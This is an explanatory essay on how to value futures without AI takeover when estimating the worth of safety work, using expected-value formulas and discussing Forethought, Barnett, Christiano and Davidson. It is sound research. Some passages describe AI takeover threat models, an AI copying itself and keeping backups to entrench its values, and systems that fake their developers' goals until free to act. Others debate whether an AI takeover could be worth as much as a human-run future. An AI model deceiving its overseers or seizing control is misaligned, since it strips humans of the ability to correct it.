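# Valuing futures without AI takeover when estimating what safety work is worth

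## What is being estimated

AI safety work tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it aims to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's future against the will of humans. Researchers and funders have argued at length about how likely a takeover is and which projects would lower the odds. They have argued much less about what lowering the odds is worth, for example how much good a project does if it cuts the chance of takeover from 10% to 9%.

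An AI takeover may or may not kill people. AI systems might release a pathogen that kills everyone, or they might gain control of governments, armies and factories and leave humans alive, perhaps even comfortable, but with no way of ever getting control back. Both count as takeovers because AI systems end up deciding what happens next. A rogue system that engineers shut down after a week doesn't count, because control has to last. A coup by a human dictator with obedient AI systems would also be a disaster, but it doesn't count because a human would be in control.

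A one-percentage-point reduction in takeover risk is usually measured against a baseline of what would happen if nobody spent the money and hours in question. Suppose the risk falls from 12% in January to 9% in December, and in between a small laboratory publishes a method for catching deceptive models. If everyone else's work would have brought the risk down to 10% anyway, the laboratory removed only one of the three points. If a large company was a month away from the same method, the laboratory may have removed almost nothing.

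Nobody will ever observe the drop in risk. A takeover will either happen or not, and the project will most likely make no difference to which. The standard way to value such a drop is to calculate its expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 has an expected value of $10, though no holder ever receives $10. The safety project's expected gain is the drop in risk multiplied by how much better a future without takeover is than a future with one.

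The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. This calculation is easy because the size of the present population is known. Valuing the whole future is harder, because nobody knows whether the future that a safety project might save would turn out well or badly.

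### The same cut in two different worlds

Researchers compare futures on a scale where the best achievable future is 1 and a future after takeover is often set to 0 for convenience. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2025) sets the top of the scale at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He defines a "near-best" future as one that achieves at least 90% of that value.

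If humans would achieve 90% of what is possible after avoiding takeover, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 of the best achievable future.

Suppose instead that humans avoid takeover, but then a dozen people seize permanent power, or everyone settles too early on a mistaken idea of what matters, and the future is worth only 5% of what it could have been. The one-point cut is then worth 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, an eighteenth as much as before. A project would have to remove eighteen points of risk to match one point in the previous example, which is impossible if the risk is only 10% to begin with.

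The value of reducing takeover risk by one percentage point depends on how valuable the future would be without a takeover. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, gives each author's guess at that value. Taylor's guesses run from 0.14 to 0.27, depending on when AI fully automates AI research, and MacAskill's run from 0.043 to 0.068. For any given date, Taylor's guess is three to five times MacAskill's, even though both use the same model. They describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses", which seems fair.

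### Why the value of the future saved dropped out

Many arguments about priorities have nonetheless considered only the reduction in risk. MacAskill describes the prevailing approach to improving the long-run future as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar rule, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome".

This is defensible if every future in which humans avoid takeover is about equally good, because the value of the future saved is then a constant. Suppose one project cuts the risk of takeover by two percentage points and another cuts it by one. If the constant is 0.9, the projects are worth 0.018 and 0.009. If it is 0.05, they are worth 0.001 and 0.0005. The first project is worth twice as much in both cases, so the constant can't change the choice between them and there is little point in estimating it.

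The value of futures without takeover cancels out of a comparison if it is the same for every option, even if it is low. Often it isn't the same. Suppose a funder is choosing between preventing takeover and preventing AI-assisted coups by humans. Fewer coups would make futures without takeover better, so their value depends on which option the funder chooses. A donor comparing work on preventing takeover with malaria nets can't cancel this value either, because it isn't a factor in the benefit of nets. That donor needs to estimate the absolute size of the benefit from preventing takeover.

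The constant also doesn't cancel when projects pay off in different scenarios. Taylor and MacAskill use "leverage" to mean the expected good an effort does if a given scenario holds, regardless of how likely that scenario is. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, but by only one point if that happens in 2035. Judged by risk alone, the early scenario offers 50% more leverage. But if the future saved is worth 0.2 in the early scenario and 0.3 in the late one, the leverage is equal, because 0.015 × 0.2 and 0.01 × 0.3 are both 0.003. The researcher should then multiply each result by the probability of its scenario. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, planning for 2035 does twice as much expected good.

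This is the main lesson of Forethought's note. People arguing about when such automation will arrive often look for the scenario where risk could be reduced most, and ignore the value of what that reduction would save. Forethought trusts this conceptual point more than its own numbers, which it thinks could differ on another day.

### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

Few estimates of the risk are about takeover specifically. Many are about human extinction, and others are about existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys almost all of the future's potential value.

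Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why it can't be the definition. Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can count as a catastrophe. Humanity could also survive and still lose nearly everything. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, with most future people living badly under it.

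Greaves favours something close to a definition by expected value: an existential catastrophe causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as the fraction, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Using expected value lets people judge whether a new and apparently permanent dictatorship qualifies by the prospects when it takes power. If the test were the value actually lost, nobody living under the regime could be sure that it qualified, since it might still fall.

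Takeover and existential catastrophe overlap, but either can occur without the other. The totalitarian regime, for example, is an existential catastrophe that doesn't require an AI takeover. Greaves points out that a takeover by AI systems that feel nothing, even one that ends in human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if those systems go on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. She doesn't say that this is likely, but the possibility means that the zero at the bottom of the scale is a simplification, and no definition of takeover guarantees that value.

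### Current estimates of the risk

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a probability of extinction means little without its time span and assumptions. It also distinguishes extinction from collapse, since a catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if some humans survive. Four estimates circulating in late 2026 differ in their time spans, their assumptions, and the outcome they estimate.

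The broadest estimate comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 of them. Kauk also put the survey's question to 241 language models, and suspects that their median answer, 10%, largely repeats their training data. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026), who is sceptical of all such numbers, quotes the estimate that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, posted in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives an estimate from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The last estimate comes from an expert panel polled in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

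| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Kauk | AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Hubinger, in Shendruk | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Irving, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
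| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

None of these estimates is exactly the chance of a takeover. The question to the researchers comes closest because it includes disempowerment, but it also covers terrorists using AI to wipe out humanity. Hubinger and Irving leave out any takeover that people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's outcome includes a disaster that kills a billion people but leaves humans in charge. The averages also don't show how widely answers varied. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

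People who estimate what safety work is worth use the probability of AI takeover as an input. Lowering it from 50% to 49% is worth exactly as much as lowering it from 10% to 9%, provided that the future saved is equally good. The starting level matters more as a limit on how much risk can be removed. MacAskill considers a case with a 20% chance of near-total loss this century, from AI or anything else, and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all of that risk gains 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future.

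### How much the long run counts

Assigning values to whole futures requires a view about what makes them valuable. Most of this literature assumes some form of longtermism, the view that the long-run future should count heavily in what people do now. A common reason for this view is that far more people, or other beings whose lives matter, could live in the future than are alive today. On that view, even the deaths of everyone now living would be a small part of what could be lost in a takeover.

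Many people reject the view that early extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves sets out several of their grounds. The view follows quite naturally from totalism, which ranks outcomes by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, because early extinction would remove most of those lives from the total. It follows much less clearly from person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad, roughly, only if it is bad for someone, because people who never exist cannot lose anything. Those who give reducing suffering strong priority over increasing happiness may not think early extinction is bad. And some hold that humans harm other animals so much that early human extinction would be a net gain even under totalism.

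MacAskill presents the essays' argument as requiring neither objective moral facts nor consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes makes acts right or wrong. Obligations to people alive today can also count, and he thinks they generally favour work on survival. "Long-term" need not mean trillions of years. But he concedes that the essays may hold little interest for someone who thinks that making outcomes better is essentially irrelevant to ethics.

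People who doubt that extinction is so bad may see little to gain from preventing an AI takeover that kills everyone, yet care a great deal about preventing one that leaves billions of people alive in lasting misery. Greaves similarly thinks they would probably still call a permanent totalitarian regime run by humans an existential catastrophe.

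## How takeover risk and the value of the future combine

Safety work can make an AI takeover less likely, and it can make the future better if no takeover happens. A method for catching deceptive AI models mostly lowers the risk of takeover. A law that stops a company's chief executive from commanding a private army of obedient AI systems mostly improves the future without takeover. One short formula covers both kinds of work, as well as projects that do both and projects that lower the risk but make the future worse.

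### Deriving the formula

Let P be the probability that the world avoids takeover. Let K be the expected value of the future if it does, and T the expected value if it doesn't, on the scale where the best achievable future is 1. By the law of total expectation, a basic rule of probability, the expected value of the whole future is the value of each case weighted by its probability:

Expected value = P × K + (1 − P) × T

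If P is 0.9, K is 0.3 and T is 0, the expected value is 0.27.

Setting T to 0 leaves only P × K. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of Taylor and MacAskill's note, justifies this in a footnote. Taylor and MacAskill set the zero of their scale at the value of a future with takeover, whatever that is, and assume for simplicity that nobody can change that value.

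A project may change P, K or both. Write Pb and Kb for their baseline values, and Px and Kx for their values if project x goes ahead. The project's gain is then:

Gain = Px × Kx − Pb × Kb

This is all anyone needs to value the project. To see how much of the gain comes from lower risk and how much from a better future, add Px × Kb and subtract it again, which leaves the total unchanged:

Gain = Px × Kb − Pb × Kb + Px × Kx − Px × Kb

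The first pair of products has Kb in common and the second pair has Px in common, so:

Gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, contains this formula with existential catastrophe in place of takeover. They call (Px − Pb) × Kb the "existential impact" of an action and Px × (Kx − Kb) its "trajectory impact". Taylor and MacAskill apply the same idea to AI takeover alone and call the two terms "takeover impact" and "trajectory impact".

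Takeover impact is the fall in risk multiplied by the value the future would have had anyway. Trajectory impact is the improvement in the future multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens, since a takeover would make the improvement worthless.

Forethought also draws the formula as a rectangle in the corner of a square with sides of length 1. The square's area represents a guarantee of the best achievable future. The rectangle has height P and width K, and its area is the expected value of the future. Lowering the risk adds a strip along the top of the rectangle, and improving the future adds a strip down its side. If P is 0.9 and K is 0.3, the rectangle is three times as tall as it is wide, so a strip down the side has three times the area of an equally thick strip along the top.

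### What a percentage point is worth

The AI safety researcher Eric Neyman puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future goes extremely well if takeover is avoided at 20%. Neyman also thinks that these extremely good futures hold most of the value at stake, and that a good-but-not-great world adds comparatively little. So 20% is a reasonable but slightly low estimate of K. If every other no-takeover world were worth 0.05, K would be 0.24.

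With Neyman's numbers, 0.75 for P and 0.20 for K, the future has an expected value of 0.15. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002, while raising K by one point adds 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.0075, which is almost four times as much.

This doesn't settle where to spend money, because a point of P and a point of K may cost very different amounts. Suppose $10 million could raise either P by 0.4 points or K by 0.1 points. Spending it on preventing takeover would do slightly more good, with a gain of 0.0008 compared with 0.00075.

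Neyman acknowledges that someone who thinks takeover is 90% likely would probably disagree about priorities. For that person, P (the chance of avoiding takeover) is only 0.10, so raising K (the value of the future that follows) by one point adds 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.001. If K is still 0.20, raising P by one point still adds 0.002, twice as much. The two gains are equal when P equals K, and a point of K is worth more whenever P is greater than K.

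However, K might not stay at 0.20. If takeover is 90% likely, the worlds that avoid it may be unusual ones in which AI progress stalled or a group of humans seized power first. Anyone who changes P that much should also re-estimate K.

Equal proportional increases in P and K raise the expected value by the same amount, since the expected value is their product. Raising P by a tenth, from 0.75 to 0.825, increases the expected value from 0.15 to 0.165, and so does raising K by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.22. The same gain therefore requires an increase of 7.5 percentage points in P but only 2 in K.

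### Projects that change both

Suppose an international agreement slows AI development by five years. Companies use the time for safety research, which raises P from 0.75 to 0.80. Governments use it to guard against coups, which raises K from 0.20 to 0.30. The expected value of the future rises from 0.15 to 0.24, a gain of 0.09.

How much of the 0.09 came from the lower risk depends on whether P or K changes first. If P changes first, the lower risk adds 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and the better future then adds 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. If K changes first, the better future adds 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075, and the lower risk then adds 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. Both splits add up to 0.09, so the total can't be used to choose between them.

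They differ by 0.005, the rise in P multiplied by the rise in K. This interaction term is the small corner in the picture that appears only when the rectangle grows both taller and wider. Forethought's formula includes the corner in trajectory impact because it multiplies the improvement in K by Px rather than Pb. The main text of the timelines note uses the baseline probability, Pb. Taylor and MacAskill can do this because they assume, for simplicity, that each strategy changes only one of the two factors. They note that many real strategies have both kinds of benefit, and that the strip down the side should then be taller.

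The corner also matters when two organisations share the work. Suppose one would raise P to 0.80 and the other would raise K to 0.30. Alone, they would achieve gains of 0.01 and 0.075, which add up to 0.085. Together they would achieve 0.09, because each makes the other's work more valuable. If a funder credits each organisation with what it would have achieved alone, 0.005 of the joint gain goes uncredited. If the funder credits each with what would be lost without it, the credits are 0.015 and 0.08, which add up to 0.005 more than the joint gain.

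The corner hardly matters for small projects. If P and K each rise by one point from Neyman's figures, it is 0.0001 out of a total gain of 0.0096. For very large changes, it can be most of the gain. Suppose P rises from 0.10 to 0.60 and K rises from 0.05 to 0.55. The total gain is 0.325, and the corner is 0.25 of that. Raising P alone would have gained 0.025, and raising K alone 0.05. Anyone judging a plan on that scale should calculate the total gain and not worry much about how it splits between P and K.

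### When lower risk makes the future worse

A project can also raise P while lowering K. In Forethought's Strong World Government example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, creating a 1% risk of extinction this century. Governments could eliminate this risk by forming a strong world government. But that government would increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

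Here P is the chance of avoiding extinction. Without the world government, the expected value of the future is 0.99 × K. With it, the expected value is 1 × 0.95 × K, which is 0.04 × K lower. In the formula, the government's existential impact is a gain of 0.01 × K and its trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05 × K. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", still recommends forming the government.

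This decision depends on the initial risk but not on the size of K, because K multiplies both sides. If the risk of extinction were above 5%, the world government would be worthwhile.

A treaty that puts one agency in charge of every large AI data centre might cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point. If the risk was 10%, P, the probability of avoiding takeover, rises from 0.90 to 0.91, and the treaty does net harm if it lowers K, the value of a future without takeover, by more than about 1.1%. If the risk was 90%, P rises from 0.10 to 0.11, and the treaty does net harm only if it lowers K by more than about 9%. Two people can therefore agree on how much the treaty would change takeover risk and the quality of the future, but disagree about signing it because one thinks takeover is much more likely to begin with.

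The world government example depends heavily on the damage being permanent. If civilisation lasts a million years, with its value spread evenly over time, and the authoritarian control lasts only the first thousand, the loss falls from 5% to 0.005%. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would easily be worth that loss.

Some people think nearly all damage short of extinction fades like this, a view MacAskill and Assadi call "persistence skepticism" and reject. They think values, institutions or shares of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. For instance, an advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, storing backups in many places and checking its current goals against the original version. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, questions this. Even an AI system with fixed values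 would keep learning about the world, and its values could drift if what it learned changed the concepts in which they are framed.

Persistence scepticism also weakens the case for concentrating on AI takeover. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a takeover wouldn't end the civilisation that humans started, even if it killed every human, because the AI systems would carry it on. If only the end of that civilisation has lasting effects, preventing takeover has little long-run value either.

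Another comment on the summary argues that a counterexample can't refute Maxipok, because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. That seems a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't justify choosing the world government, and someone facing that decision would do better to work out both parts of the formula.

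### Three versions of the model

MacAskill and his co-authors have used three versions of this model. All three multiply a probability by a value, but they differ in which disasters the probability covers.

*Supplement* (MacAskill 2026, first published by Forethought in 2025) calls the two factors Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). Surviving is the probability that no event by 2100, whatever its cause, makes a future of near-zero value almost certain. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if civilisation survives in this sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* is similar, but its first factor is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In the timelines note, the first factor is only the probability of avoiding AI takeover, so every other disaster lowers K.

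| Event | Surviving and Flourishing | *Beyond Existential Risk* | Timelines note |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that leaves nothing of value | Lowers S | Lowers P | Lowers P |
| Engineered pandemic that ends civilisation for good | Lowers S | Lowers P | Lowers K |
| Permanent human dictatorship that leaves almost nothing of value | Lowers S | Lowers P | Lowers K |
| Permanent human dictatorship that halves the value of the future | Lowers F | Lowers K | Lowers K |

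"Surviving" here means avoiding a future of near-zero value, rather than humans staying alive. MacAskill warns in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that a 20% existential risk doesn't imply an 80% chance of survival, because some existential catastrophes leave people alive. The *Supplement* counts a future as near zero only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI takeover that leaves 0.05% of the best feasible value therefore lowers S, but one that leaves 2% lowers F. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering also lower F, because their value is far below zero.

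MacAskill admits that this can be unintuitive. The *Supplement* considers dividing futures by whether humans control them, but rejects the idea for two reasons. The line between human control and its absence is blurry, and futures outside human control may be worth more than zero, so some people should be trying to improve them. The timelines note draws a similar line. It avoids the second problem by measuring value relative to the takeover outcome and assuming that nobody can improve that outcome, but the line is still blurry.

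### Why the numbers can't be swapped

Estimates of F are usually higher than estimates of K from the timelines note, because F leaves out worlds that a pandemic or a coup has already ruined. Combining a probability from one version with a value from another will give the wrong answer.

Taylor's guesses for a world where AI fully automates AI research in 2035 show how large the error can be. Taylor gives a world without takeover an 80% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. If it does, Taylor gives it a 96% chance of avoiding other catastrophes, such as pandemics and great-power war. If it avoids both, Taylor's remaining guesses imply a future worth about 0.358. Multiplying the three numbers gives a K of 0.275.

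With a 10% risk of takeover, P is 0.90 and K is 0.275 in the timelines version. Converting these to the Surviving and Flourishing version moves the coups and other catastrophes into the probability, so S is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.96, or 0.691, and F is 0.358.

| Probability used | Value used | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.90 | K = 0.275 | 0.247 | Correct |
| S = 0.691 | F = 0.358 | 0.247 | Correct |
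| S = 0.691 | K = 0.275 | 0.190 | 23% too low, because it counts coups and other catastrophes twice |
| P = 0.90 | F = 0.358 | 0.322 | 30% too high, because it leaves them out |

The conversion is approximate because it assumes that these coups and catastrophes leave almost nothing of value, which is roughly how Taylor and MacAskill treat them in their calculation. A dictatorship that preserved 2% of the best feasible value would belong in F.

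A similar mistake is easy to make when valuing a single project. Cutting takeover risk from 10% to 9% raises P by one percentage point, but it raises S by only 0.77 points, because a coup or some other catastrophe would ruin some worlds that escape takeover. The cut is worth 0.00275 in either version if the calculation is consistent, but someone who assumes that S also rises by one point will get 0.00358.

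The conversion also brings two of MacAskill's estimates closer together. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) suggests that a surviving future would be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. In the timelines note, MacAskill's K for 2035 is 0.068. Removing coups and other catastrophes from that K raises it to about 0.081.

A smaller difference between F and K is how they treat risks after this century. F is the value of the future if civilisation survives this century and long afterwards, perhaps for a billion years. MacAskill leaves the probability of that later survival out of the model because he assumes it is the same for every action being compared. This doesn't affect how projects rank, but it means that S × F overstates the expected value of the future. If S is 0.8, F is 0.1 and the chance of later survival is 50%, the expected value is 0.04, not 0.08. K, as the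 timelines note defines it, should already include these later risks.

The versions also set zero at different points. Zero in the *Supplement* is the extinction of all life that began on Earth, while zero in the timelines note is a future with takeover. Suppose that, measured from extinction, a future with takeover is worth 0.05 and a future without it is worth 0.24. Measured from takeover, the future without it is worth 0.19 out of a possible 0.95, so K is 0.20.

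The choice of version also affects what people call their work. Taylor and MacAskill list preventing AI-enabled coups as an example of trajectory impact. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a permanent global totalitarian regime is an existential catastrophe, so preventing a coup that would lead to one has existential impact. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suspects that most bad outcomes that could become permanent would leave the future less than 10% as good as it might have been, which would make them existential catastrophes. If so, much of what the timelines note calls trajectory impact is existential risk reduction. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* uses an older division, between making civilisation last longer and making it better on average while it lasts. On that division, preventing a takeover by AI systems that would run a bleak civilisation for a billion years would be a trajectory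 change.

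## What a future with AI takeover is worth

Setting the value of a takeover to zero shortens the arithmetic, but AI systems that gain control will go on to do something with the world, and it could be good, worthless or terrible. With T, the expected value of the future given takeover, back in the formula, a project that raises P and changes nothing else has this gain:

Gain = (Px × K + (1 − Px) × T) − (Pb × K + (1 − Pb) × T) = (Px − Pb) × (K − T)

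Preventing a takeover secures a future worth K but gives up one worth T. If K is 0.20, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point has these values:

| T | K − T | Gain from a one-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 (half of K) | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 (above K) | −0.05 | −0.0005 |
| −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

If T is above K, preventing takeover does harm, and more effective work does more harm. Raising K by one point is worth 0.01 × P in every row, so a high T also favours improving the future over preventing takeover.

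The same T matters more when K is low. A T of 0.04 reduces the value of preventing takeover by a fifth if K is 0.20, but by four fifths if K is 0.05. People who expect little from a future run by humans therefore have the most reason to estimate T carefully. Measuring value from the takeover outcome, as Taylor and MacAskill do, still requires this comparison, because anyone guessing K must then judge how much better a future without takeover would be than one with it.

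T is an average over very different takeovers. If 90% of them would be worth 0, 9% worth 0.3 and 1% worth −1, T is 0.017. A small chance of a very good or very bad outcome can affect T more than the typical outcome does.

### Why a takeover might leave almost nothing

The classic argument for a T close to zero is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). It argues that valuable things exist because something that values them works to create them. An AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible will take whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and it has no reason to make anything worth having. Yudkowsky does not object to a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, and expects one if things go right.

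Getting most of human values right may not help much. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all of them but lacks boredom, and so replays one perfect experience forever. Another mind enjoys the feeling of discovery or love without discovering or loving anything. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so no one exists to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this third mind is possible, but if it is, a takeover could produce a technically advanced civilisation with no welfare.

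On this view, the ingredients of value multiply rather than add. If ten ingredients each score 1 and one of them falls to 0, the product is 0. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that machine learning systems rarely miss one ingredient entirely. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do, and instead get many things slightly wrong. If all ten ingredients score 0.95, the product is still about 0.60.

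Grace also points out that humans would probably disagree with one another even after long reflection. A future run by an AI system whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by other people. But Grace makes one large exception, for a system that understands its situation and fakes the goals its developers want until it is free to act. Its real goals could be almost anything. Such systems are among the most likely to take over, so the face comparison is a better reason to think takeover unlikely than to think T is high.

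Few people need T to be exactly zero. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, counts the value of a takeover as near zero if it is between −0.001 and 0.001 on the scale that puts the 99.99th percentile future at 1. They chose a range because, from many perspectives, a takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. If "survival" meant avoiding a value of exactly zero, nearly all current work on the long-run future, including preventing takeover, would arguably count as improving futures in which civilisation survives.

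Rounding a near-zero T to zero usually makes little difference. If K is 0.20, a T of 0.001 lowers the value of preventing takeover by half a percent. But MacAskill and Trammell's range for the value of a surviving future goes as low as 0.01, and with a K that low, the same T would lower it by 10%.

### Why it might leave a lot

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that T could be about as high as K for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the universe to contain as much welfare as possible. He gives some reasons to estimate T higher and others to estimate K lower.

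Barnett argues for a higher T because AI systems that don't share human preferences may still have experiences that matter. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Conscious paperclip makers might get real satisfaction from paperclips, much as people do from luxury watches. Barnett also doubts that AI systems would have goals as arbitrary as making paperclips, since developers train them largely on human writing.

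The case for a lower K is that obedient AI would mostly serve its owners' consumption. People mainly want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and few are total utilitarians. Some human preferences could even prevent conscious AI systems from existing. Barnett imagines people protecting wild land that could have held data centres running immense numbers of them. Any conscious AI workers would exist because they produced goods efficiently, and that would be equally true after a takeover.

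Barnett concludes that alignment work, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. Barnett thinks it is clearly valuable for someone who cares mainly about people alive today or about the survival of the human species, and supports it partly for that reason.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies in a comment on Barnett's essay that most of the value in the future will come from people deliberately trying to create it, not from the side effects of consumption. If people holding 10% of all wealth wanted to fill the universe with good lives, while the rest competed for status by buying land on Earth, the 10% could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply because the others wouldn't much want it. Human selfishness would then reduce the future's value far less than Barnett supposes.

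Barnett answers that happiness counts equally whether it comes from selfish or altruistic motives, and that AI systems might care about welfare as much as humans do. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to Greenblatt's own values than AI systems that seized power would. Small disagreements could also greatly reduce the value produced. Two agents might both try to create the best possible experiences, yet one could produce 100 times less value per unit of computing power by the other's standards.

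Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, offers a toy model in the same discussion. There are a million possible sets of values, all compatible with human moral concepts, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including Shah's. Without AI takeover, each of those 1,000 gets an equal share of the future, so Shah's values get 1/1,000. After a takeover, the AI system's values are drawn at random from the million, so the expected share for Shah's values is 1/1,000,000. By Shah's values, T is then a thousandth of K.

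The result depends on the size of the pool. If training on human data narrowed it to 2,000 sets of values, Shah's would get 1/2,000 after a takeover, and T would be half of K. Barnett thinks creating good experiences is a simple goal that many kinds of mind might arrive at. Barnett also points out that each new human generation partly redraws its values, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Shah accepts that values drift between generations but expects future humans to have much more in common with people today than a misaligned AI system would. On this view, T depends heavily on whether concern for everyone's welfare is a common product of intelligence or an accident of human history.

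The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more cautious than Barnett about handing over control. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano says that people who would welcome any AI successor tend to see AI systems as humanity's children, but that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. He gives the example of an automated PepsiCo, which might spread through the universe maximising something like profit. Christiano also separates an AI system's welfare from the value of what it would do. A system might deserve kindness because it would suffer if people mistreated it, but still fill every galaxy with things of no value.

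Even so, Christiano thinks some unaligned AI systems would be good successors. To qualify, a system must be preferable to a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth zero, a future under a good successor must be worth more than 90% as much as a future under aligned AI.

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, describes a way to find such a system that Christiano suggests in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* Humans would simulate a civilisation that faces the same choice they do, whether to hand power to an alien intelligence of its own making. If the simulated civilisation cooperated, by empowering aliens who were themselves cooperative, humans might have reason to empower that civilisation. One reason is the golden rule, and a stranger one is that humans might themselves be in such a simulation and could gain power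 by cooperating. Finnveden finds this "incredibly complicated", and it is far from anything a laboratory could use.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AI pursuing its own ends would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, but thought that further reflection could move this to 0% or above 90%. If K is 0.20, recovering 25% makes T 0.05, and cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0015, rather than the 0.002 it would be worth if T were 0. Christiano still strongly prefers aligned AI because humans who stay in control can think for longer and hand over power later, but can't take it back after a takeover.

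### When people survive a takeover

Whether humans survive a takeover has little effect on T if the long-run future is what counts. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. If the AI systems had no reason to spare anyone, their industrial expansion would probably kill everybody, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping humans alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even very slight concern for humans might be enough for the systems to spare them.

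A commenter on Greenblatt's notes doubts this. A billionth of all reachable galaxies could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI system might want that galaxy more than it wants humans to live. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up that small share, and that people often show such willingness. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

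If value is proportional to resources, an AI takeover that leaves humans a paradise on Earth but wastes everything else adds perhaps a billionth to T. A longtermist can ignore that, but for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, whether humans get that paradise determines almost all of the value. So two people can agree about what would happen in a takeover and still value it very differently.

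### Takeover by a human instead

A small group of humans could use obedient AI systems to seize permanent power. Such a future counts towards K because humans would be in charge. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, Tom Davidson compares this outcome with AI takeover and leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

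Davidson first compares the average AI system with the average human, and expects the AI system to live up to human moral standards better. The reason is that evolution favored humans who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful and kind, and can watch them far more closely than society watches people.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter answers that humans also talk more nicely than they act, and that AI systems facing human incentives may behave much like humans. The commenter also doubts that anyone will be able to detect selfishness in a superhuman system. Davidson also worries that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as writing software, which reward steady progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. A system with those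 drives could waste large parts of the future, though Davidson would still expect it to create a lot of value by human standards.

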